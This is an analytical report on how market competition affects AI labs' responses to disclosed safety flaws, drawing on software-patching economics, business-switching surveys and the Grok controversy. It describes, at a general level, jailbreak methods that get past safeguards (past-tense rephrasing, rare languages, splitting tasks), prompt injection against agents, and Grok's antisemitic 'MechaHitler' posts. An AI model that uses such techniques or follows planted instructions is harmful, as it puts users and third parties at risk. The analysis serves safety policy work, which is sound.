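# Whether competition among AI labs sharpens or blunts their response to public safety flaws

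## The choice a lab faces when a safety flaw becomes public

AI labs, the companies that train large AI models and sell access to them, build in safeguards so that the models will not help with certain harms, such as cyberattacks. Outsiders regularly find ways around these safeguards. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), someone got past the cyberattack restrictions on a new Anthropic model within days of its release. A safety flaw is a weakness like this one, which lets a model do harm, or lets someone make it do harm, that its developer meant to prevent. Public disclosure means making the flaw known beyond its finder and the developer. Some finders write to the lab first, but according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the channels for reporting AI flaws, people post many of them straight to social media.

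Suppose a researcher posts a prompt that gets a lab's best model to write working attack code. Three other companies sell models of about the same quality, and the lab plans to release a new one next month. It can pull engineers off that release to repair the weakness, or it can carry on and hope the story fades. The three rivals make the repair more likely if customers who read the news can switch to another supplier the same day. They make it less likely if a late release costs the lab sales, or if the same prompt works on the rivals' models too, so that nobody gains by switching. The overall effect of competition depends on how large each of these effects is in a given case.

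### Flaws, safeguards and responses

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by more than 100 experts, describes some that take little skill: rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense, writing it in a language that was rare in the training data, or splitting the task into smaller steps.

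In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a model reading it for a user follows them against the user's interest. The danger is greater with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act on the web toward a goal with little human oversight. A chatbot that follows a planted instruction gives a bad answer, but an agent can send a file or make a payment. Prompt injection harms the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker and the harm falls on somebody else.

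Labs train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those that look dangerous. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The classifiers may therefore block a programmer looking for a weakness in her own code. Widening the margin is one way to block a newly published jailbreak, but it also disrupts more of customers' legitimate work. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, so "fix" is a better word here than the software industry's "patch", which suggests that the flaw is gone.

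Once a flaw is public, a lab has roughly five options. It can fix the flaw by retraining the model or its classifiers until the technique and its close variants stop working. It can block only the published prompt and leave variants working. It can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after a reported jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). It can dispute the finding, as Anthropic did when a researcher claimed to have broken the same model's safety controls and the company replied that the technique did not bypass its classifiers (Daily Security Review, 2026, *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*). Or it can say nothing and keep selling the model. A lab can combine these, for instance by disputing a report in public while its engineers train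 a new classifier.

### A rule for the decision

It helps to shrink the choice to two options, fixing now or carrying on for the time being. A lab that cares only about money fixes now if

*m × V + g > c + d*

Here *V* is the revenue at stake, say the next three months' sales of the affected product, and *m* is the share of it that the lab would lose by doing nothing but keep by acting. The term *g* is the expected cost from governments and courts that a prompt fix would avoid, such as a fine, a lawsuit or an order to take the model off the market, each weighted by its probability. The costs of acting are *c*, the cost of the fix, including engineers' time and business lost when a new safeguard blocks legitimate requests, and *d*, the cost of delaying other releases.

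Rearranging the rule shows that the lab acts when *m* exceeds *(c + d − g) / V*. So the larger a lab's sales, the smaller the share it must stand to lose for a given repair to be worthwhile. Polinsky and Shavell's law review article *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), which weighs lawsuits against market pressure, similarly argues that manufacturers with large sales have more to lose when buyers come to think a product dangerous.

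Rivalry enters mainly through *m* and *d*. Rivals raise *m* by giving unhappy customers somewhere to go, whereas a monopolist's customers can only do without. Switching costs, meaning what a customer loses in money, time or function by changing supplier, hold *m* down even in a crowded market. Rivals lower *m* when they have the same flaw, because customers then have little to gain by moving. A shared flaw also spreads the bad press over several companies, so each suffers less from it, an effect called dilution of blame. Longpre and colleagues describe universal flaws that can affect many developers' systems at once.

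Competition raises *d* because a rival can win customers while a lab delays a release. A lab's release pressure is the loss it expects from shipping later than its rivals. Competition also affects *c*, though less obviously. If a stricter classifier refuses a programmer's harmless request, she can take it to a less cautious competitor, so the same clumsy fix costs a lab more when its customers can switch.

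An invented example shows how easily the answer changes. A lab earns $400 million a quarter from a coding product, and somebody publishes a jailbreak. A fix would cost $9 million in staff time and lost business, and the lab expects $4 million in legal and regulatory costs. These figures stay fixed while *m* and *d* vary.

| Situation (all figures invented) | *m* | *m × V + g* | *c + d* | Decision |
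|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 1% | $4m + $4m = $8m | $9m + $3m = $12m | Carry on |
| Three rivals without the flaw | 8% | $32m + $4m = $36m | $9m + $15m = $24m | Fix now |
| Three rivals with the same flaw | 2% | $8m + $4m = $12m | $9m + $15m = $24m | Carry on |
| Three rivals without the flaw, one about to launch a new model | 8% | $32m + $4m = $36m | $9m + $40m = $49m | Carry on |

The monopolist carries on because its customers can't leave. With three rivals selling sound products, the lab makes the opposite choice, but it carries on again if the rivals share the flaw or a launch is imminent. In the last row, customers are as ready to leave as in the second, but the lab still carries on because it has more to lose from a late release. It would change its decision there only if *g* rose from $4 million to more than $17 million. A believable threat of a government order could raise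 it that much.

In practice, the lab isn't given these numbers. It has to guess *m* before any customer has left, and its guess will be worst for the kinds of flaw the public has never seen.

### Four meanings of competition

People who call competition good or bad for safety often mean different things by it. Some mean the number of rivals. Others mean how much a single firm dominates, which can differ between markets with the same number of firms. Economists often measure market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, by adding up the squares of the market shares. Four firms with 25% each score 2,500, while one firm with 70% and three with 10% each score 5,200.

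Dominance has opposing effects on the rule. Customers of a dominant lab may find the alternatives poor, which lowers *m*, but a lab far ahead can also tolerate a delay more easily. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites work on research races without a finish line, in which a larger lead gives the front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed.

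The race to release is a separate factor that acts through *d*. Askell and colleagues argue that a company loses most by developing carefully when being first is worth most. They also concede that being first may be worth little, because a late entrant can learn from the leader's research and from an established market. Some studies find that these benefits often outweigh the head start. Their pessimistic analysis therefore assumes at least a moderate advantage for the first mover. Most formal work on AI races makes a similar assumption. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions one model in which a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

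The last meaning is how easily buyers can compare products. Three rivals have no effect on *m* if customers cannot tell which of the four models is safest. Polinsky and Shavell observe that Volvo has been able to charge extra for its cars, apparently in part because they did especially well in crash tests. AI buyers are less able to judge safety. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who cannot inspect the software that flies the plane.

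These meanings of competition can imply different effects even within one model. *Competition, product safety, and product liability* (Chen and Hua, 2015) models an industry in which firms invest in safety partly to protect their reputations. Making the products more alike lowered prices, which made a good reputation less valuable. Adding more firms also made reputation less valuable, but it reduced the savings from neglecting safety too, so the socially optimal level of legal liability could rise or fall as firms entered. Chen and Hua concluded that the relationship depends "on how competition is measured". Their firms invest before an accident rather than repair after a disclosure, but the effect of lower prices applies in both cases. Close substitutes raise *m*, but they also reduce the profit margin on *V*, so a lab loses less with each customer who leaves.

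### Speed and quality

Competition may affect the speed and quality of a lab's response differently. Speed is the number of days between disclosure and action. Quality includes whether the fix stops reworded versions of the attack, whether it lasts, and how much legitimate use it blocks. Anthropic's new classifier of June 2026, for example, stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. Neither result measures how well it handles techniques nobody has reported yet. Bengio and colleagues find that attacks on safeguards across the industry succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

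Customers and journalists can see when a lab announces a fix, but few can check whether a slightly altered prompt still gets around it. A lab that fears losing customers therefore has a reason to ship a narrow block quickly and call the matter closed. In that case, competition would make the response faster but perhaps less thorough. A slower response is not necessarily more careful, either. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Hao (2008) used a model of software vendors to show that a longer grace period before disclosure does not always produce a better patch.

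### Harm to people who are not customers

The rule includes only losses that reach the lab. This is a serious limitation, because many victims of a safety flaw have no dealings with the lab.

An unsafe product can lose much of its market when it hurts its own customers and they know it. Polinsky and Shavell cite Tylenol, whose market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules, and Audi, whose sales dropped 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, even though a later US government study blamed the drivers. The market penalty is weaker when harm is small, rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to a product. Polinsky and Shavell see no such penalty when the victims are strangers to the firm, such as fishermen after an oil spill. They doubt that lawsuits by customers are worth their cost for many widely sold products, but they think the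 case for liability to strangers is stronger.

Most jailbreaks are more like the oil spill than the Tylenol case, because the user gets the answer he wanted and the harm falls on others. A hospital that loses its records to the resulting attack may never have bought anything from the lab, and may never learn which model the attacker used. Other customers have little personal reason to leave, and some will resent the stricter classifier that follows. Prompt injection is closer to the Tylenol case, since the customer's own files leak. On this reasoning, rivals should put more pressure on a lab over prompt injection than over jailbreaks, unless business customers also leave over jailbreaks because they are embarrassed or fear being sued themselves.

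Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and they usually conclude that firms left to the market spend too little on preventing it. Bengio and colleagues apply this to AI with the example of fake intimate images, which harm the people who appear in them but not the company that built the image generator. Courts and regulators can make the lab pay for such harm, which means a larger *g* in the rule. Bengio and colleagues are unsure how well existing law can do this for AI, because harms are hard to trace to a design choice and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users.

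*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. It models one provider that sells an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. The businesses bear the cost of the chatbots' errors. A business that reduces its errors lowers its costs and takes sales from the others, so competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates return only part of the benefit to it. The model covers only lower-impact errors, such as those that damage a business's reputation or lead to a fine, and its main version has a single provider, so it offers little evidence about rivalry between labs or harm to third parties.

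One remaining assumption is that a lab cares only about money. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, adopt it as a worst case but say they do not believe it, because people run these companies and many of them care how their products affect others. They add that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so. When a jailbreak endangers only strangers, the staff's own scruples may push a lab to fix it more than anything a rival does.

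## How rivalry affected the speed of software patches

For decades, software vendors have had to choose between repairing a public flaw and carrying on without a repair. Databases list each known security flaw with a severity score, and vendors announce the day a patch comes out. Economists can therefore measure how long a vendor takes to patch a flaw after learning of it, and check whether vendors with more rivals take more or less time. The two main studies found opposite results.

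Patch time is a narrow measure. Users stay exposed until they install the patch, and some patches are poor. It is also unclear whether AI labs, whose fixes are seldom complete, respond to the same pressures. But patch time is one of the few signs of a company's effort on security that outsiders can measure.

### Vendors that share a flaw

Unrelated companies often ship the same code, such as a library that decodes images or a standard way of sending messages across a network. When somebody finds a security flaw in it, all of them need a patch at about the same time. Because only some of these companies compete with one another, economists can compare how they handle the same flaw and see whether it matters who else has it. In *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) used such cases to distinguish two ways other vendors can lead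 a company to patch sooner.

Arora, Forman and colleagues describe one way rivalry speeds up patches, which they call the disclosure threat. Attackers can compare a program before and after an update, see which parts changed, and work out what was wrong. If a router maker and a printer maker use the same faulty code and the printer maker patches first, it has in effect published the flaw in the routers. A vendor that expects this has a reason to patch before the others, or soon after them. They estimated that the threat brought patches forward by about 24 days.

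The other is the competition effect, which occurs only when vendors sell similar products. Suppose two companies sell rival database programs with the same flaw, and one patches it in a week while the other takes three months. Customers can see which company was slow and hold it against that company when they next buy. The estimated competition effect averaged 52 days, more than twice as large as the first effect.

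A company suffers less from a flaw when its rivals have it too, because the blame is diluted, but this protection lasts only until one of them patches. The remaining vendors are then selling a product with a known hole next to one without it, and attackers have a better idea of where the hole is. Waiting becomes much riskier as soon as a rival patches, and a vendor can't know in advance when that will happen. Rivalry can speed up software patches in this way because each vendor can usually close the hole completely on its own.

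Arora, Forman and colleagues also found that vendors with larger sales patched faster. A 10% increase in a product's sales was associated with a patch about 2.5 days earlier. This fits the decision rule because higher sales raise *V*, while a patch costs about the same to write however many customers there are.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), a later version of the work, distinguishes a direct effect from vendors in the same market that share the flaw and an indirect effect from vendors in other markets that share it. The evidence supported both, so a company's patch time depended partly on firms it did not compete with. The 24 and 52 days come from the workshop paper, which divided the influences slightly differently, so they are best read as a first estimate of the size of these effects.

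Vendors that share a flaw with other vendors may patch sooner for reasons other than rivalry. When the flaw is in a common component, the component's maker may write one fix for everyone who uses it, which lowers each vendor's cost *c*. Widely shared flaws also attract more attention from the press and from the bodies that coordinate security reports. Both explanations would make non-rivals patch faster too, so they cast more doubt on the estimated effect of the disclosure threat than on the estimated competition effect. The competition effect is measured by how much faster vendors patch when the other affected vendor sells a similar product than when it does not, and neither a common fix nor general publicity easily explains that difference.

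The workshop paper also argues that users lose less when more vendors share a flaw, to the extent that earlier patches reduce their losses. But a delay between one vendor's patch and the next can hurt users. *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), a study of how 8.4 million Windows computers received patches, includes 80 flaws in code shared by two applications. The patches for the two applications came out up to 118 days apart, with a median gap of 11 days. During that gap, users of the slower application are worse off than if neither patch had appeared, because attackers can study the patch for the other one. The threat of disclosure hurries slow vendors by putting their customers at risk, and that risk lasts until the vendor releases a patch.

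### Publicity and its price

One vendor's patch affects how fast others patch partly by making the flaw public, and flaws can become public in other ways too. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured how disclosure affects patch time, using data from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear on a given day, if none had appeared already. If the daily chance without disclosure were a constant 1%, disclosure would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

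Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. The slower response suggests that a notice from CERT/CC, which every corporate security department reads, puts more pressure on a vendor than a post on a mailing list. Open source vendors, whose code anyone can read and often help repair, responded faster than closed source vendors.

A comparison of raw patch times would have given the opposite result. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reran the analysis on the same data, begins with a graph in which publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than flaws that only the vendor knew about. The post suggests, sensibly, that people who find dangerous flaws tend to report them privately, and that vendors patch dangerous flaws first, whoever knows about them. Publicly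 disclosed flaws could therefore take longer to patch on average even if disclosure sped up the patch for each one.

After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the post concludes that patches took 35% longer when the report was private, but its printed results don't support this. The post used a Cox regression, in which a positive coefficient means that the event comes sooner, and its average coefficient for private reports is positive. The 35% is therefore an increase in the daily chance of a patch when the flaw stays private. The sign also changes between years, and the model explains little of the variation. The reanalysis therefore doesn't support the view that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The published estimate is better evidence, since Arora, Krishnan and colleagues checked it against a second public data set and got consistent results. Still, the reanalysis shows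 that the answer depends heavily on separating the effect of publicity from the kind of flaw that becomes public.

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when a flaw was announced, after adjusting for the movement of the market as a whole. For the large companies in the sample, this came to some $0.86 billion per announcement. The loss was greater for severe flaws, for flaws with no patch ready on the day, for small vendors, and in competitive markets.

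That last result fits the idea that rivals raise *m*. But a fall in the share price reflects only investors' forecast of lost sales, and they may misjudge how many customers will leave. The fall still matters for the speed of the response, because managers who own shares lose money the same day, long before any customer's contract comes up for renewal.

### Browser makers and the case for fewer rivals

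The opposite view starts from an older worry about monopoly. In 2003 seven computer security experts, including Daniel Geer and Bruce Schneier, published *Cyberinsecurity*, a report on the danger of what they called an IT monoculture. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) sums up the report's case in two arguments. The first is that when nearly everyone runs the same system, one flaw exposes nearly everyone to the same attack. The second is that a dominant vendor has less incentive to make its product secure, because its market power protects it.

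The attacks of 2017 show that the arguments about exposure and incentives are separate. The WannaCry and Petya malware disrupted English hospitals, Spanish telecoms companies and Ukrainian banks. Both worked only on Microsoft Windows, which then ran 87% of desktop computers, and this supports the warning about exposure. Yet Microsoft, the dominant vendor, had released a patch in March, two months before WannaCry struck, and many of its customers had not installed it. One case can't settle whether dominant vendors are generally slow to patch, so Jo, an economist then at Telecom ParisTech, tested the incentive argument on web browsers.

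Browsers are a good case for studying how rivalry affects patching because users pay nothing for them, so vendors have to compete on speed, ease of use and safety. Vendors earn money from search engines, which pay for the traffic that browsers send them. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, got over 90% of its revenue this way, and Google paid Apple about $1 billion in 2014 for searches made in its Safari browser.

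Jo collected 586 flaws that browser vendors learned of and patched between 2007 and 2016. The flaws came from the Zero Day Initiative, iDefense and Google's Project Zero, which look for flaws or pay others to find them, report them to the vendor and record the date. The average patch took 100 days and the slowest took 302. Jo's count of competitors included every browser with more than 0.5% of the market in the quarter when the flaw was reported, and it ranged from four to eight.

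After adjusting for the severity and type of flaw, the age of the software, the vendor and the date, Jo found that having one fewer rival was associated with a patch about five days earlier. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from less than one day to about ten. Patches also came faster when the market was more concentrated. The sum of squared market shares, a measure of concentration, ranged from about 2,500 to 5,750 over the decade, and the estimate implies patches about 28 days faster at the top of that range than at the bottom. By contrast, earlier studies of airlines, banks, hotels and law firms had all found that more competition improved quality.

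### Why more rivals can mean less effort by each

Jo explains the result with a model in which *n* browser makers compete for a fixed number of users. Firm *i* chooses a level of security, *sᵢ*. A share *B* of all users is loyal and never switches, and firm *i* has *bᵢ* of these. The others divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to security, so that a browser twice as secure as another gets twice as many of them. Each user brings in revenue *a*. Reaching security level *sᵢ* costs *φsᵢ²/2*, where *φ* (phi) sets how expensive security is. Each further improvement costs more than the last, but the cost does not depend on how many people use the browser. With *S* for the sum of all the firms' security levels, the profit of firm *i* is

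*a × [bᵢ + (1 − B) × sᵢ/S] − φsᵢ²/2*

The firm keeps improving security until the last small improvement earns just what it costs. An extra unit of security earns *a(1 − B)(S − sᵢ)/S²* in new users' revenue and costs *φsᵢ*. The firms differ only in their loyal users, who don't affect this balance, so all of them choose the same level *s*, and *S* equals *n × s*. Putting that into the condition gives *a(1 − B)(n − 1)/(n²s) = φs*, and solving for *s* gives

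*s = √((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ)*

The number of firms matters only through *(n − 1)/n²*. This is the product of *(n − 1)/n*, the percentage by which a firm's users increase when it makes its browser 1% more secure, and *1/n*, its market share. These correspond roughly to *m* and *V* in the decision rule. The table sets *a/φ* to 1 and assumes that no users are loyal.

| Firms | Gain in own users from 1% more security | Share of the market | Security level chosen by each firm |
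|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67% | 33% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.75% | 25% | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.88% | 12.5% | 0.33 |

A monopolist spends nothing on security, because everybody uses its browser anyway. A single rival gives it a reason to spend. Further rivals make users a little more responsive to security, but that response is already close to its ceiling of 1%, while each firm's share of the market keeps shrinking. With two firms, a vendor that makes its browser 10% more secure gains about 2.4% of the whole market. With eight firms, the same improvement costs as much but gains only 1.1%. As rivals are added, each firm therefore spends less, although the industry as a whole spends more.

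The model assumes that users know exactly how secure each browser is, that they care about nothing else, and that a safer browser draws nobody new to the web. It also leaves out other reasons a monopolist might patch, such as avoiding lawsuits or protecting its other products. The zero in the first row follows from these assumptions, and Jo's data can't test it because the market never had fewer than four browsers. The data apply only to the lower part of the table, where each additional firm reduces effort.

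Loyal users also lower security. If one vendor has 60% of the market and four in five of its users would never switch, 48% of all users are loyal (*B* = 0.48), and the security level falls by 28% for every firm. The dominant vendor and its rivals lose the same amount of incentive, because they all compete for the smaller pool of users who might switch. In Jo's version of the monoculture argument, the problem is users who don't switch, and a vendor's size matters mainly because large vendors tend to have many such users.

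### What the browser data can bear

Jo also tested whether dominance slows a vendor down, by marking the flaws in browsers that held more than 40%, or more than 50%, of the market at the time. Jo concluded that highly dominant vendors patched more slowly and gained less speed from having few rivals. This is the weakest part of the study, because only 13% of the flaws, or about 76, were in browsers above the 40% line, and 9% were in browsers above 50%. The estimates were also statistically significant in only one of the two kinds of regression Jo ran.

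Even the significant estimates imply that a dominant vendor patches more slowly only when it has few rivals. With eight browsers on the market, a vendor with more than 40% of the market patches about a quarter faster than a smaller one. With seven, which is close to the average number, there is hardly any difference, and with four the dominant vendor takes about twice as long. The same regressions also imply that vendors patched severe flaws more slowly than mild ones and that patching slowed over the years, while Jo's other main regressions imply the opposite on both. Dominance may affect patching speed in browsers, but these estimates are poor evidence for it.

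The main result also relies heavily on data from Microsoft. Internet Explorer accounted for 441 of the 586 flaws, while Chrome, which had over half the market by 2017, accounted for only 32. The study is therefore close to a history of how Microsoft's patching changed as the browser market changed. Jo adjusted for differences between vendors, but this adjustment can't separate the effect of rivals on Microsoft from everything else that happened there in those ten years.

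The number of competitors was the same for every flaw reported in a given quarter, so the study has 586 patch times but at most 40 observations of competition. Patches got faster by about a day and a half each quarter, or roughly two months over the decade, while concentration tended to rise. Jo's regressions control for a steady trend, but an improvement that came in jumps, such as a new engineering process, could still look like an effect of concentration.

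The patch-time data exclude flaws that vendors never patched, so the data would not show whether strong competition led some vendors to leave flaws in old products unfixed or to fix more of the difficult ones.

Flaws that became public on the schedule of the programme that found them were patched about 49 days sooner than flaws that became public later, one of the largest differences in the study. At least part of this gap arose because the speed of the patch affected whether a flaw counted as disclosed on time. The programmes set deadlines of three months at Project Zero, four at the Zero Day Initiative and six at iDefense, but they also published a flaw once its patch was out, and they did not always enforce the deadline. A flaw patched on day 30 therefore counted as on time because the vendor had been quick, while one patched on day 200 counted as late if the programme had waited for the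 vendor. The multiplier of nearly two and a half in Arora, Krishnan and colleagues is a better guide to the effect of publicity.

For browsers, at least, how the vendor was organised affected patch times more than gaining or losing one rival. Firefox patches came about 25 days sooner than Internet Explorer's. In a separate comparison, browsers with an open source engine, the part that draws the page, were patched more than 15 days faster than the rest. Each extra point on the ten-point severity scale brought a patch forward by about five days, as much as the departure of one competitor.

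*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), a revised version of the study, uses browser patches from 2009 to 2018 and reaches the same two conclusions. Higher market concentration can make vendors more responsive, but the benefit weakens when one vendor becomes too dominant. The agreement suggests that the findings don't depend on the exact years chosen, but it adds little independent support because both versions cover the same market and much of the same period.

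### How both studies can be right

The studies measure competition differently. Arora, Forman and colleagues treat it as greater when more vendors have the same flaw to patch, while Jo treats it as greater when more browsers are on the market, whatever flaws they contain. Either measure can therefore rise while the other stays the same.

Going from four browsers to eight slows the patching of some flaws and speeds up the patching of others. If a flaw exists only in Internet Explorer, no other company is patching it, so users can't compare Microsoft's speed with a rival's, and no rival's patch can reveal the flaw to attackers. The four new browsers do take users from Microsoft, which then has less to gain from patching quickly. If the flaw is in an image library that every browser uses, each new browser adds a company that might patch first, which would make the others look slow and give attackers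 a clue to the flaw.

The evidence on sales supports this account. Arora, Forman and colleagues, whose main finding was the opposite of Jo's, found that patches came 2.5 days earlier for each 10% of extra sales. When an eighth firm joins seven equal ones, each of the original seven loses an eighth of its sales, which on that estimate would delay its patches by about three days. Jo's figure of about five days per rival is close to that. Browsers were never of equal size, and the estimates come from different products and years, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that much of the delay Jo measured arose because each firm had fewer customers to share the cost of a patch.

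The products and periods also differ. Jo describes the earlier work as covering a wide range of software from 2000 to 2003, when a vendor could lose a sale by being slow to patch. Browsers were free to users and made their money from advertising. Jo's model treats revenue per user as fixed, so new rivals reduce a firm's number of users but not the revenue from each. Where customers pay, price competition would also lower revenue per user, as in Chen and Hua's model.

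The shared-flaw research is stronger evidence than the browser study on the effect of a rival with the same flaw, because it compares companies facing the same defect, whereas the browser study compares one market with itself at different times. Its larger estimate, 52 days, also concerns the comparison that customers can actually make. Jo's evidence on the number of firms is thin but consistent with the arithmetic of fixed costs. Together, the studies suggest that patches should come fastest where a few vendors of similar size share flaws and their customers can see who is slow and can leave. Patches should come much more slowly from many tiny vendors with different flaws, or from a monopolist whose customers can't leave. Neither study tested that combination directly.

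Patch time also does not measure how many flaws needed a patch. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a vendor that decides when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. Because a patch is a fixed cost, a vendor with a large market has an incentive to release early with more bugs and patch later. A monopolist in the model releases with fewer bugs, but later than would be best for society. When two firms compete, the one whose product customers value more always releases earlier than the monopolist would, with more bugs, and then spends more on patches. Its customers may still be better off, because they get the program sooner and receive better support. But the vendor with the better record on patches would be the one that had shipped more flaws.

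## Whether customers leave a lab over a disclosed flaw

Software vendors patched a shared flaw faster when a direct rival had it too, probably because they expected customers to notice which vendor was slow. An AI lab is under similar pressure only if its customers would leave. A customer will leave only if they hear about the flaw, mind it enough to want another supplier, and are able to switch.

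The share of customers a lab loses is the share who hear about the flaw, times the share of those who want to leave, times the share of those who can. If any of these is small, most customers stay. Suppose 60% of a lab's customers hear about a flaw, a quarter of those want to switch, and half of that quarter can do so within three months. The lab then loses 7.5% of its customers. If a prompt fix would have kept them all, this is close to the 8% loss at which the lab in the invented example chose to fix its coding product. If only one in twenty of those who hear about the flaw wants to leave, the loss is 1.5%, and the same lab with the same costs doesn't fix the product.

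### Business customers can move, up to a point

Most large companies already use models from several labs. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives for the venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI. They found that 81% of the companies were using or testing at least three model families, compared with 68% under a year earlier. In a Harris poll of 600 chief information officers, reported by the software vendor Dataiku, 81% expected to rely on two or more providers in 2026. A company that already has a contract with a second lab and has checked that lab's security can send it more work without much preparation.

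The second lab isn't always a substitute, though. In the Dataiku poll, 93% of the information officers thought that different models were better at different jobs. Wang and colleagues found OpenAI ahead in general chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic ahead in software development and data analysis. A company that drops a lab over a flaw in its coding model may therefore have to accept worse code, even if it already uses another lab.

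Switching also becomes harder as a company builds more of its work around one model. Wang and colleagues report that switching costs are rising, and that many OpenAI customers still run older models because they work well enough. In a survey by Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications, nearly half of business leaders named data migration and dependence as top concerns about vendor lock-in. Labs have reason to encourage this. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, thought one of Anthropic's main tasks was to become so integrated into its customers' work that switching would be almost impossible.

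Some business customers switch labs quickly. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on OpenAI's finances, describes a Wall Street Journal chart of spending through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many labs' models from one account. OpenAI's share of the money going to either OpenAI or Anthropic was about 20% in January 2026, nearly 60% in the weeks after it launched GPT-6 in September, and around 35% by the start of December. OpenRouter's users chose a tool that makes changing models easy, so they are probably the most mobile customers a lab has. They seem to have switched because of the quality of each new release.

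### Why businesses say they switch

Companies give safety more weight when asked why they switch models. Willison (2024) quotes a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which 46% of organisations named security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model. Price came next at 44%, then performance at 42% and new capabilities at 41%. These figures are too close to rank with confidence. "Security and safety" also covers much more than jailbreaks, and some respondents may have been thinking about where the lab stores their company's data.

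Menlo, however, reports that Anthropic's share of the business market doubled that year from 12% to 24%, partly because some companies left OpenAI's GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Claude became the better model. Wang and colleagues also attribute Anthropic's more recent gains to its most advanced models. The two surveys come from investors with stakes in rival labs, so their shared finding that customers move to more capable models is more believable than it would be from either survey alone.

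A lab can also lose market share without losing customers. In the a16z survey, OpenAI lost share of its customers' spending to Anthropic and Google, yet spending on all three grew strongly. Much of the apparent switching is new spending on a newer supplier. Neither survey reports how many companies dropped a lab altogether, and a lab deciding whether to fix a flaw needs to know how many customers might leave.

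A general reputation for safety may matter more to these buyers than any single flaw. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, credits the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big business. Help Net Security's opinion piece *Does Anthropic deserve the trust of the cybersecurity community?* is written from the viewpoint of security staff who buy from the labs. Its writer still trusted Anthropic in early 2026 but would hesitate to give the company deep access to an employer's source code, because Anthropic had loosened a published safety commitment, so its caution now depended partly on what its competitors did. A slow response to a flaw might damage trust in the same way, but only if it were slow enough for such buyers to notice.

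### Grok and the US government

Few buyers could have missed the public failures of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, so those failures are a good test of whether buyers care about flaws they know about. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments and, as Fortune (2025) reported, at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the posts, apologised and blamed a change to its code.

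The Pentagon gave xAI a $200 million contract within days of the posts, according to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. Officials must have started work on a contract of that size well before the posts, so the award doesn't prove that they considered the posts and dismissed them, though they didn't stop the award either.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the federal government, hesitated longer. Futurism, summarising a Wired report, said that GSA leaders asked about progress on the Grok deal in the week after the posts, to the disbelief of their own staff. Shortly before the planned announcement, staff were told to remove Grok from the offer. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported that the agency launched a government-wide AI platform in August without Grok. Anthropic and OpenAI had already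 signed agreements with the agency. Two of Wired's sources believed the posts were the reason for Grok's removal. The GSA denied that it had made a final decision. Musk's recent falling-out with President Trump could also explain the delay.

The deal came through on 25 September, about eleven weeks after the posts, although more than 30 advocacy groups had asked the government to keep Grok out. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) reports a price of 42 cents for each agency until March 2027, against $1 a year for ChatGPT. If the posts caused the delay, xAI lost less than three months of access to customers who would pay it almost nothing at first.

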